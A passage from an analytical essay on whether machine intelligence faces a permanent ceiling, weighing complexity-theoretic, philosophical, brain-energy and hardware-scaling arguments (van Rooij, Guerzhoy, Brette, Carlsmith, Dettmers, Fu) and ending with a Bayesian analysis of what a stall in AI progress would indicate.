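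Rapaport also denies step 3. Emulating a brain means reproducing its inner workings, whereas AI researchers mostly want a machine that performs somewhere within the human range, by whatever means. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but no human driver is that reliable. Every model leaves something out, and Rapaport thinks a mind that left nothing out would be too overwhelmed to act. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." People build steam engines and computers, though Landgrebe and Smith list both as examples of systems that defy mathematical analysis.

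They do have a good answer to anyone who bases premise 2 on the physical Church-Turing thesis. They accept that a computer could work out what a brain will do, given its equations and starting state, but argue that nobody could ever obtain these, because they involve roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and an environment that constantly exchanges energy and information with the brain. This is a serious obstacle to simulating a brain exactly, but it doesn't affect a machine that reaches the same competence another way.

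Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, make the related argument that scientists might be unable, even in principle, to explain the mind in physical terms, although physicalism is true. If so, engineers could not build a mind by first understanding one. But people have developed plenty of technology without first understanding how it works. Breeders improved wheat and cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was, and engineers trained language models on English without first writing down a theory of it.

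Language models have already cast doubt on one of the book's claims. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data to train a network that would respond appropriately in any given conversation. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he doubted that it understood anything. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith describe language models as partial models that get syntax mostly right, and much of their criticism concerns the tests. OpenAI, for instance, stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training.

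Landgrebe and Smith concede that a broken test doesn't show that the capability is missing, and that models also make smaller but measurable progress on tests that resist this kind of leakage. But that progress counts against their prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training. Rapaport suspects that statistical learning won't reach human level on its own. He compares the argument to a correct proof that no ladder can reach the moon, which doesn't consider rockets.

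### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating human-level AI by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They grant that cognition is a form of computation and that human-level AI is possible in principle.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and the behaviours that people display in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, present or future. For each situation, some share $c$ of the possible behaviours counts as human-like. Within a fixed limit on program length, she has to find an algorithm whose response to a randomly drawn situation satisfies

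$$P(\text{human-like response}) \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $c$ is the success rate of random guessing, and $n$ is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. If 4 out of 16 behaviours would pass as human, $c$ is 25% and Dr Ingenia has to do slightly better. Her margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. She doesn't have to find such an algorithm every time. Her chance of finding one may also shrink, but no faster than one over a fixed power of $n$. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

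They prove it intractable by a reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve it efficiently could also solve a problem already known to be hard. That problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of $n$ bits, each with the label 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program labels every string correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody has a method that stays practical as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The reduction runs:

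1. Suppose that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Give M the labelled strings, with each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour".
3. Run M many times, test each resulting program on fresh strings, and keep the best.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will have found one that beats chance. If none exists, nothing M found can beat chance. So the test reveals which case holds.
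5. That would be an efficient solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So there is no such M.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is using $\mathcal{D}$ in two senses. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it is any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. A method that can learn human behaviour might be unable to learn Hirahara's strings, and then step 2 fails. The proof does show that no method can efficiently learn every such distribution, which computer scientists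 have known in some form since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof otherwise works unchanged, so it would also show that no machine can learn to classify these photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. The same method would even prove that it is intractable to learn whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey. Photographs and human behaviour both have a great deal of structure, which a learner with the right built-in biases can exploit. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

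Guerzhoy's criticism looks decisive against the proof as published. He claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour hard to learn, not that it is easy. To repair the proof, someone would have to give a precise mathematical definition of human behaviour and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Some parts of it certainly are. For example, no learner can predict the messages of a person who encrypts them with a secret random key, but nobody would call a machine unintelligent for failing at that.

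But if the theorem did cover human behaviour and every way of learning it, it would be hard to explain how children learn to behave like the people around them. They do so from a few years of noisy examples, whereas Dr Ingenia had perfect examples in any quantity and could use whatever method children use. A defender of the theorem could reply that children's genes give them a brain already suited to what they will have to learn. This may well be true, but it supports Guerzhoy's argument, because it means that a learner with a suitable starting design can succeed, and engineers are free to look for such a design.

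Defenders of the theorem can still ask where children got theirs. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich, Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues examine three theories on which evolution gave the mind an efficient architecture, and argue that these theories only move the intractable problem from the mind to evolution. This criticism of the theories could be correct, but it cannot show that the problem is insoluble in practice, because evolution produced human brains with a finite number of organisms in finite time.

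Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that evolution did not have to match a sample of human behaviour, as Dr Ingenia must; it just happened to produce people. This avoids an absurd conclusion from the theorem, but engineers can make the same reply. A machine can reach human level at repairing software or proving theorems without working as a person would. It can also learn by trial and error, using a test of whether the repair works, which is a different formal problem from AI-by-Learning.

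Cognitive scientists generally assume, according to *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, that people have only those abilities they can exercise in a realistic time with limited resources. So when a model of a human ability turns out to be intractable, they usually conclude that the model is probably wrong. *Theory Before the Test* (2021), by van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio, recommends adding constraints in such cases. Its example is an animal choosing among feeding sites, a problem that becomes manageable if the animal never considers more than about five. Applying this advice to AI-by-Learning would mean looking for whatever makes human behaviour learnable for children and adding it to the definition.

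### Whether the brain is a computer

In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* from his 2026 book, the neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to calling the brain a biological computer. A computer is programmable, meaning that a user can change some of its parts at will to make it serve a purpose. In a brain, people usually take these parts to be the synaptic weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons, and Brette asks who changes them.

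He argues that evolution does not program the brain. The genome specifies proteins and constrains development, but it contains no map of synapses that natural selection could change. Programming also requires a goal, so anyone who says evolution programmed the brain is describing intelligent design, not Darwinism. He also denies that the brain programs itself. Synapses change through particular biological processes, not however their owner wants, so a cat can't turn itself into a chess player.

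Brette then turns to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed that a network of simple model neurons can carry out any logical function if someone chooses the right connection weights. He answers that a heap of transistors can do the same if someone wires it up correctly, but a heap of transistors isn't a computer. The modeller decides which quantities are fixed settings and which change as the network runs, whereas in a living brain everything changes together and nobody outside can adjust the settings.

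Brette argues persuasively that the brain is not "programmable", which weakens Hassabis's case that the brain is general because it is approximately a Turing machine. If nobody can program a brain, a theorem about what programmable machines can do does not establish what a brain can do. Brette also undermines the quick inference that because the brain is a computer, other computers can do what it does.

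Premise 2 doesn't depend on that inference. A thunderstorm isn't programmable and has no software, yet meteorologists simulate thunderstorms on computers. What a brain *is* and what a computer could reproduce are separate questions, and some philosophers object to claims about the first but accept claims about the second. *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley*, a post about the 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, treats computational modelling of the nervous system as legitimate science and objects only to the further claim that neurons literally perform computations.

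Rapaport argues that an imitation of information can be the real thing, so simulated thinking need not be unreal in the way that a simulated storm is. Whether a person or a machine does the work, a correct proof is valid and a repaired program runs. The machine might lack inner experience, but a ceiling on capability concerns what machines can do.

### Which objections would restore a ceiling

None of these critics' arguments, even if sound, would establish a permanent ceiling on machine intelligence. Brette's does not rule out any machine. If Lucas and Penrose are right, digital computers will never match human mathematicians, but other machines still might. That would be bad news for today's industry, whose designs all run on digital computers. If someone repaired the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, it would rule out machines that learn to be human-like from samples of human behaviour,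 which is a good part of how companies train language models today. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that the creation of minds cannot be automated by any route. That would amount to a permanent ceiling, but their theorem covers only learning from samples.

Dualism about behaviour would imply a permanent ceiling if engineers had no way to give a machine a non-physical mind. Among the materialists, only Landgrebe and Smith have an argument that would imply one, and it would be a limit of human engineering, not of physics. Their argument requires both that nobody will ever be able to model a mind and that nobody can build one without a model. The first claim is possible, but the second is much harder to believe, since evolution produced brains without a model of anything and engineers already train systems whose inner workings they cannot describe.

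## Energy and hardware limits

A machine that needed more electricity than the world generates to match a brain would be useless, even though it would be possible in principle. The brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a laptop charger delivers, while the largest AI data centres draw close to a gigawatt. Some writers take this contrast as proof that much better machines are possible, while others see it as a sign that engineers will never catch up.

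### Where the 20 watts go

The estimate that the brain uses about 20 watts comes from how much glucose it burns. Scans show the resting cortex using about 0.4 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, and burning a mole of glucose releases about 2.8 million joules. At that rate, a 1.4-kilogram brain would use about 26 watts. The figure for the whole brain is nearer 20 because the white matter under the cortex burns less. A cruder calculation gives the same answer, since a resting adult uses roughly 100 watts and the brain uses a fifth of that.

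Some authors use a lower figure for the brain's power use. Krauss chose 10 watts, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) uses 12 watts. National Geographic's *You’re a Dim Bulb* traces the 10-watt figure to the poet Paul Valéry. A factor of two hardly matters here, because other numbers in the comparison are uncertain by factors of thousands.

Very little of this energy goes to computation in the narrow sense, which is roughly the summing of a neuron's incoming signals until it fires. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, added up the cortex's uses of ATP, the molecule that cells make from glucose to power their work. The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication, which is the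 sending of pulses from firing neurons to other neurons, at 3.5 watts. The rest of the 20 watts covers other parts of the brain, general upkeep and the energy that cells lose as heat when they make ATP. Sandberg cites an older breakdown in which 38% of the brain's energy keeps neurons and their support cells at their resting voltage and 13% is used for firing. Firing takes so much energy that the brain can't power more than about 1% of its neurons firing at the same time.

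This does not mean that a machine could do the same job on 0.1 watts, since neurons must also spend energy sending their results to other cells. On a chip, too, moving data takes energy. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), but fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much.

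Over twenty years, a 20-watt brain uses

$$20\ \text{W} \times 20\ \text{years} \times 8{,}766\ \text{hours per year} \approx 3.5\ \text{MWh},$$

or about four months' electricity for an average American home. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. That would run about 285 brains from birth to age 20, and GPT-3 was nowhere near human level.

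The 3.5 MWh figure counts only the brain's own energy use since birth. Including the rest of the body would bring the total to about 17.5 MWh at the adult resting rate, and that still excludes the energy used by parents and teachers. Both figures also exclude the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. A constant 20 watts is a simplification for children, whose brains take a larger share of the body's energy, nearer half in infants according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

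Copying also changes the comparison, because a thousand copies of a model need only one training run. If that run took 1,000 MWh, each copy's share is 1 MWh, less than a third of what a brain uses by age 20. The brain's advantage in training energy therefore depends on how many copies of the model people use.

### How much computing matches a brain

Comparing a brain with a chip requires an estimate of how much computing the brain's work amounts to. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). For the standard reference, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimation.

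The **mechanistic method** estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance. In the simplest version, the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The **functional method** starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex, and scales up the computing power needed for that job to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less because nobody is sure what the visual cortex is doing, and the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. He thinks the visual cortex gives weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low, while some recent models of retinal neurons point to higher numbers.

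The **limit method** uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation, since the brain has limited energy and some computing steps require a minimum amount of it. The **communication method** estimates the brain's computation from how much information moves within it, and Carlsmith mentions it mainly in the hope that somebody will develop it.

Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required below 10%. He also warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this and that the numbers "should be held lightly". Showing that some amount of computing is enough is easier than showing that it is necessary, because an undiscovered method might need far less.

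Ralph Merkle had reached a similar figure by a different method in 1989. Sandberg reports that Merkle divided 10 watts of usable power by 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, the energy needed to pass a nerve signal one step along a fibre. This gives 2 × 10¹⁵ steps a second.

Emulating a whole brain could take much more computation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes estimates from a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of simple firing neurons, 10²² for a model of each neuron's electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that includes the cell's chemistry. These figures estimate the computation needed to copy how the brain works. They are often quoted as requirements for human-level AI, but a machine may not need to copy the brain to match its abilities.

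### The brain against a chip

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Nvidia's B200, a chip that many AI data centres use, is rated at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and draws about 1,000 watts, or 2.25 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. On these numbers, the brain is about 22 times as efficient. The next table repeats the calculation at both ends of Carlsmith's range and at the much higher level that he thinks is unlikely to be necessary.

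| If matching the brain takes | Brain's FLOP per joule | Which is more efficient? | Power to do it on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | The chip, by 4.5 times | 4.4 W |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | The brain, by 22 times | 440 W |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | The brain, by 2,200 times | 44 kW |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁹ | The brain, by 22 million times | 440 MW |

So whether the brain or the computer is more efficient depends on the estimate. People who say the brain is a million times more efficient than a computer are using a high estimate, often without saying so.

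The comparison also depends on the choice of computer. Frontier, which *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* describes as the fastest supercomputer of its time, reached 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 21 megawatts, or 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule. At Carlsmith's central figure, the brain is about 600 times more efficient. But Frontier was built for high-precision arithmetic, which uses more energy per operation and which AI rarely needs. The paper itself calls translating nervous systems into FLOP/s "at least not trivial, or at worst a mismeasurement."

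Rated speed also overstates the chip's real performance, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If a B200 did useful work at 20% of its rated speed and still drew full power, every figure in the last column would be five times higher. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain and the chip would then be about equally energy-efficient.

Memory is a bigger problem. Carlsmith assumes that the machine has enough of it. He mentions that Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic connections in his brain simulation, and had to regenerate them at every time step instead. Even at one byte per synapse, storing a brain's synapses would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B200 holds about 190 gigabytes, so holding everything in fast memory would take roughly 500 to 5,000 chips, which would draw 0.5 to 5 megawatts rather than 440 watts. Running only one machine on them would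 waste most of their computing power, since even 500 chips can do enough arithmetic for over a thousand machines at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. If those machines are copies with the same stored connections, they can share the memory, as companies already do when they serve many users from one stored copy of a language model. Each copy would then draw about 440 watts, provided that people want a thousand copies and that moving data between the chips doesn't cancel the energy saving.

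### The Landauer limit

Physics does set a minimum price for some kinds of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ must release at least $kT \ln 2$ joules of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to

$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J per bit}.$$

Twenty watts is therefore enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. Sandberg gets 1.6 × 10²² because he uses an energy per bit that is less than half the correct value. Carlsmith's limit method is based on this bound. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP that a computer would need to reproduce its work, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match it. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, but some of the experts he consulted were quite confident in it.

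How close the brain comes to this limit depends on what counts as a computing step. Sandberg cites a simple model by Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf in which a neuron loses about one bit each time it fires. With 10¹¹ neurons firing about once a second, the minimum power would be 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, and the brain uses about 67 billion times that. But if every synapse does as much computation as a detailed electrical model of a neuron, which takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s to run, the total for about 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses is around 10²¹ FLOP/s. The brain could then erase only about seven bits per FLOP, and a computer doing the same arithmetic at body temperature could hardly use less energy. That much detail may be unnecessary, because a simpler model by Izhikevich reproduces much the same firing with about a hundredth of the arithmetic.

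Jacob Cannell argued in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong that the brain is close to the best physics allows for a practical computer. In his view the Landauer limit understates the energy such a computer needs, because erasing a bit with the minimum energy is unreliable and erasing it dependably takes dozens of times more. Most of the energy goes to wiring, and he thinks wires need a minimum amount of energy for every bit they carry over a given distance.

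Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times more energy than the physical ideal. Their finding is about computation, while Cannell's case rests largely on communication, so both could be partly right despite the apparent contradiction. Critics of Cannell on the forum answered that moving a bit has no fixed minimum energy per metre. Light in an optical fibre, for example, loses very little energy over a kilometre. Engineers can also lower the Landauer limit by cooling the machine, though refrigeration uses energy, or avoid much of it with reversible computing, which erases almost no information. Sandberg notes that reversible machines still need energy to correct errors.

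If Cannell is right, machines will never do a brain's work on much less than 20 watts. Nothing in his argument suggests that they can't do it at all. This energy limit would restrict how many human-level machines a power station could run and how cheaply machines could surpass us.

### The case that hardware will fall short

Krauss estimated that chips would need 120 years to match the brain's energy efficiency. He divided the 10 terawatts he thought a computer as capable as the brain would use by the brain's own 10 watts, which gives a gap of 10¹², or about 2⁴⁰. By his count, chips doubled their operations per watt every three years, so the 40 doublings needed to close the gap would take 120 years.

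Sandberg worked backwards from the 10 terawatts. At 25 nanojoules per operation, the average for computers in use at the time, that much power supports 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is more than most estimates of the brain's capacity. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip used for most AI work, could already transcribe speech fairly well, and Sandberg thought this was hardly a hundred-billionth of what a brain does. He also cited a doubling time of 1.57 years, which would cut Krauss's 120 years to 63.

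Hardware progress since then supports Sandberg's position. B200s running at their rated speed could do Krauss's 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second on about 180 megawatts. Most of the fall from 10 terawatts comes from using a good chip instead of an average computer, since the Titan X, the best consumer GPU that Sandberg lists, would have needed only 16 gigawatts. But the B200 still does about 90 times as many operations per joule as the Titan X. That means efficiency doubled roughly every year and a half, although part of the gain comes from using less precise arithmetic.

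Other old estimates have become outdated in the same way. The bioengineer Kwabena Boahen, quoted in National Geographic, estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second and said that an equally powerful computer would need a gigawatt. At one FLOP per event, B200s would need about 4.4 kilowatts, not counting memory. *AHaH Computing* (2014) scaled up an IBM simulation of a cat-sized cortex and estimated that simulating a human-sized one in real time would take over 7 gigawatts. It focused mainly on the energy spent moving data between memory and processor every time a connection changes, which is still a problem.

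Dettmers, who works on making large models run efficiently on GPUs, makes the strongest case for a hardware ceiling. In comments on LessWrong from around 2020, he wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He argued that the brain packs far more computing into a small space than any silicon device ever will, and that silicon at that density would overheat. He also argued that nobody could manufacture such a device even with perfect cooling, because makers of three-dimensional memory struggled to stack a few extra layers without ruining most of the product, and their tools were already close to physical limits.

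Dettmers also doubts that engineers will ever have the tools to build such a machine out of biology. They would have to understand the brain at the level of proteins and assemble those proteins from scratch, but the instruments are too big to measure parts so small and tightly packed. Living tissue is the only substrate known to work, so if he is right about both silicon and biology, the existence of brains offers engineers very little help.

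A machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull, so a data centre can spread its chips over a large area and cool each one separately. Dettmers argued that clusters still have a maximum useful size, because light travels at a fixed speed, networks get less efficient as they grow, and doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time. He allowed for a gain of one or two orders of magnitude from designs that spread better across chips, but said the only real hope was quantum computing, around 2035 to 2037.

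The limit set by the speed of light is the weakest part of Dettmers's argument. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. In that time light in an optical fibre covers about 300 kilometres, so a machine that wide could send signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does. The machine must also carry enough data at once, which is harder, and the resources this requires support his argument.

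Much also depends on his estimate that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a level that Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance of being necessary. A reader in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* observed that the analysis becomes a lot more reasonable if one replaces "AGI" with "whole brain emulation". That seems right. Heat and density are serious obstacles to a silicon replica of the brain, but they aren't evidence of how much computing some other design would need. Around 440,000 B200s could in theory supply even 10²¹ FLOP/s, and companies have been building clusters of 100,000 chips and more. It is still unclear whether 440,000 chips could work together efficiently.

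Dettmers expected hardware to reach all these physical limits "within a couple of years", after which models would not improve much further. The hardware forecast has been more accurate than the forecast about models. The V100, Carlsmith's example of a good chip in 2020, ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The B200 is only about twenty times as fast, well within the two orders of magnitude that Dettmers thought realistic, but models have continued to improve greatly.

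### Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025 Dettmers published an essay on the same theme, and OODA Loop's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* includes its opening. He complains of "very sloppy thinking" about AGI, particularly in the Bay Area, by people who forget that computation is physical. Turck (2026), in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, introduces a podcast debate between Dettmers and Dan Fu, a computer scientist who had written a reply. There Dettmers mainly argues from the overhead of moving data to and from memory, diminishing returns, and his claim that GPUs won't improve meaningfully any more. Ordinary computers keep memory and processor apart, so every calculation has to wait for its data, a delay engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck. A bigger memory is slower because it is further from the processor. His essay estimated that scaling had one more year left, or perhaps two.

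*The Reticle Limit* (Anderson, 2026) gives some support to his pessimism about chips. It starts from the largest area that a chip-making machine can print in one piece, which today's biggest processors nearly fill. Anderson then examines a marketed 30-fold improvement between chip generations and finds that the hardware itself improved by 47%. This is one person's blog, and a gain of 47% per generation would still double performance in under two generations, but it suggests that the headline numbers overstate how fast the silicon is improving.

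Fu replies that the industry wastes most of the hardware it has. Together AI, where he leads research on low-level GPU software, reports in its summary, *Research POV* (2025), that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' rated arithmetic capacity, and that systems answering users often use less than 10%. He also calls current models a lagging indicator, because they were trained on older hardware and did not yet reflect the newest clusters. Together AI has an obvious interest in this view, but low utilisation is a well-known problem.

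Raising hardware use from 20% to 100% would give a factor of five, though nobody will quite reach that. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, which Fu also recommends, might give another factor of four where it works. Together these make a factor of 20 at most in training, or a little over four doublings. That is a few more years of progress at the historical rate, and these gains can be made only once. Fu argues convincingly that the limit is further off than Dettmers thinks, but he doesn't show that there is no limit.

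Neither argument has much bearing on other kinds of machines. Dirk Bruere, a reader, complained in the essay's comments (2025) that Dettmers had ignored analogue hardware such as memristors, which store a value where they compute with it. Memristors could avoid some of the traffic between memory and processor. People have promised large savings from them for many years, but GPUs still do most of the computing.

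The forecast's shorter deadline falls in December 2026 and its longer one in December 2027. So far progress doesn't appear to have halted, since the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept climbing. The index can't distinguish gains due to bigger computers from gains due to better training methods, so Dettmers could be right about the computers even if training methods keep improving. But his earlier "couple of years" passed without the models levelling off, which should lower confidence in a second short deadline based on much the same reasoning.

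Dettmers does think AI is useful. He told Turck's listeners to use AI agents "or be left behind", and he says in *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) that what used to take a year of engineering and experiments now takes weeks or even days. He expects the most exciting research of the next decade to come from university labs because they have few GPUs. If that happens, progress will depend less on the hardware he expects to stagnate.

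### When a cost becomes a ceiling

A one-gigawatt data centre draws 50 million times as much power as a brain, so it could be 50 million times less efficient and still have enough power to run one machine that does a brain's work. The energy gap alone therefore makes machine intelligence more expensive but does not put a ceiling on it. Aeroplanes similarly use far more energy than geese, but they have been crossing the Atlantic for a century.

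A human-level machine could still be too expensive to run. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel puts the price of renting a gigawatt of AI computing at $10 to $13 billion a year. The upper figure is $13 per watt per year, including chips and buildings. At that rate, a human-level machine that needed 440 watts would cost about $5,700 a year, one that needed 44 kilowatts about $570,000, and one that needed 440 megawatts about $5.7 billion. At 20% utilisation, each would cost five times as much.

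An employer who pays $100,000 a year for a skilled worker would break even on a machine that draws about 7.7 kilowatts. That much power supports 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at the rated speed of a B200, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ at 20% utilisation. Both numbers fall between Carlsmith's central figure and the top of his range. A machine that runs day and night works over four times the hours of a full-time employee, which raises the break-even point by the same factor. So cost could keep human-level machines out of ordinary jobs even if they existed. A government or a large company might still pay millions a year for one that did valuable research, and people would then know how to build it and have a strong incentive to make it cheaper.

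Energy becomes a practical ceiling when a single machine needs more power than anyone can supply. Emulating a whole brain down to the chemistry of the cell would take about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which would require about 4.4 terawatts on B200s. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. Anyone who believes this level of detail is necessary should expect no human-level machine unless chips improve a great deal. A machine that needed only 10²² FLOP/s would require 4.4 gigawatts, which is expensive but not out of the question.

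Some energy arguments against superintelligence are flawed because their conclusions depend almost entirely on the estimate used for the brain's computing power. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* holds that a superintelligence would need far more energy than civilisation has available, which makes it highly unlikely in the foreseeable future though not impossible in principle. By the same sums, a superintelligence that needs as much computing as a million human brains would draw 440 megawatts at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, about half the power of one large data centre. At 10¹⁷ it would draw 44 gigawatts, and at 10²¹ it would draw 440 terawatts, over twenty times humanity's total energy use.

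Training an AI model could hit a limit sooner than running one. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about a billion times more computation to train than to classify one picture. If each step up in general capability took ten times the power of the last, developers who started at one gigawatt would reach a terawatt after three steps, more than a quarter of the world's electricity. Such a paradigm would stall for lack of power or money while still far from physical limits. Before then, the industry might run short of equipment. Patel expects the supply of lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to be the tightest constraint on AI computing by 2030, and he doesn't expect power in the United States to be a problem.

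A stall of this kind could last a long time, but it would depend on the efficiency of the chips and methods in use, and the brain is evidence that much better efficiency is possible. If the brain's work takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, then some arrangement of matter gets 2,200 times as much useful computing from a joule as a B200 does. If it takes only 10¹³, the chips are already efficient enough and the missing part is software. Evidence that computers are wasteful next to brains is therefore also evidence that physics leaves room for improvement. Dettmers's argument still gives reason to doubt that engineers can make those improvements with silicon, or with anything else they know how to manufacture.

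## What a stall would tell us about current methods

If AI stopped improving below human level, the cause could be the current paradigm, the substrate AI runs on, or the limits of human engineering. The existence of brains rules out only a limit set by physics. Most people would blame the paradigm, but that makes sense only if a stall was more likely under that explanation than under the others, or if there is separate evidence for it.

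### Four explanations of one stall

Imagine a forecaster who is sure that one of the four limits lies below human level but doesn't know which. Ignoring what she knows about brains, she gives a 60% probability to the paradigm, 15% to the substrate, 15% to human engineering and 10% to physics. AI then stalls for ten years, even though investors keep funding research and no government bans it.

She now has to ask how likely this was under each limit. A limit of the paradigm lasts only until someone finds a better one, which could take less than ten years, so she puts the chance of a ten-year stall at 50%. Replacing silicon would probably take longer, and the other two limits never lift, so she uses 90% for those three. (She doesn't use 100%, because progress could slow to a crawl without stopping.) Bayes's rule tells her to multiply each prior by the chance of a stall and rescale the results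 so that they add up to one:

$$P(H_i \mid \text{stall}) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(\text{stall} \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(\text{stall} \mid H_j)}$$

| Limit | Prior | Chance of a ten-year stall | After the stall, ignoring brains | After the stall, counting brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 60% | 50% | 45% | 53% |
| Substrate | 15% | 90% | 20% | 24% |
| Human engineering | 15% | 90% | 20% | 24% |
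| Physics | 10% | 90% | 14% | 0% |

Brains could not exist if human-level intelligence were physically impossible, so in the last column the probability of a physical limit is zero and the probabilities of the other three limits are proportionally higher. A limit in the paradigm is about 2.2 times as likely as one in the substrate in both columns. The existence of brains therefore doesn't help her choose among the other three limits.

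A long stall is evidence against a limit specific to the current paradigm, because long stalls are more typical of limits that are hard to remove. Taking brains into account, the forecaster should have given a paradigm limit a 67% probability beforehand, and the stall lowers it to 53%. If the stall lasted thirty years, and the chance of that was only 12.5% under a paradigm limit but still 90% under the other explanations, the probability would fall to 22% instead. The numbers are invented, but with any priors, "we just need a new paradigm" becomes a weaker explanation the longer people look for one without success.

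She could learn more by checking whether developers were still adding chips and data when scores stopped rising. If they were, a shortage of hardware would be an unlikely cause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a small example from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked improvements in method that other companies had made. A decade of similar results would point to the methods as the cause of a stall, though one model's results are not enough to show that a stall has happened.

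### Words heard by a child

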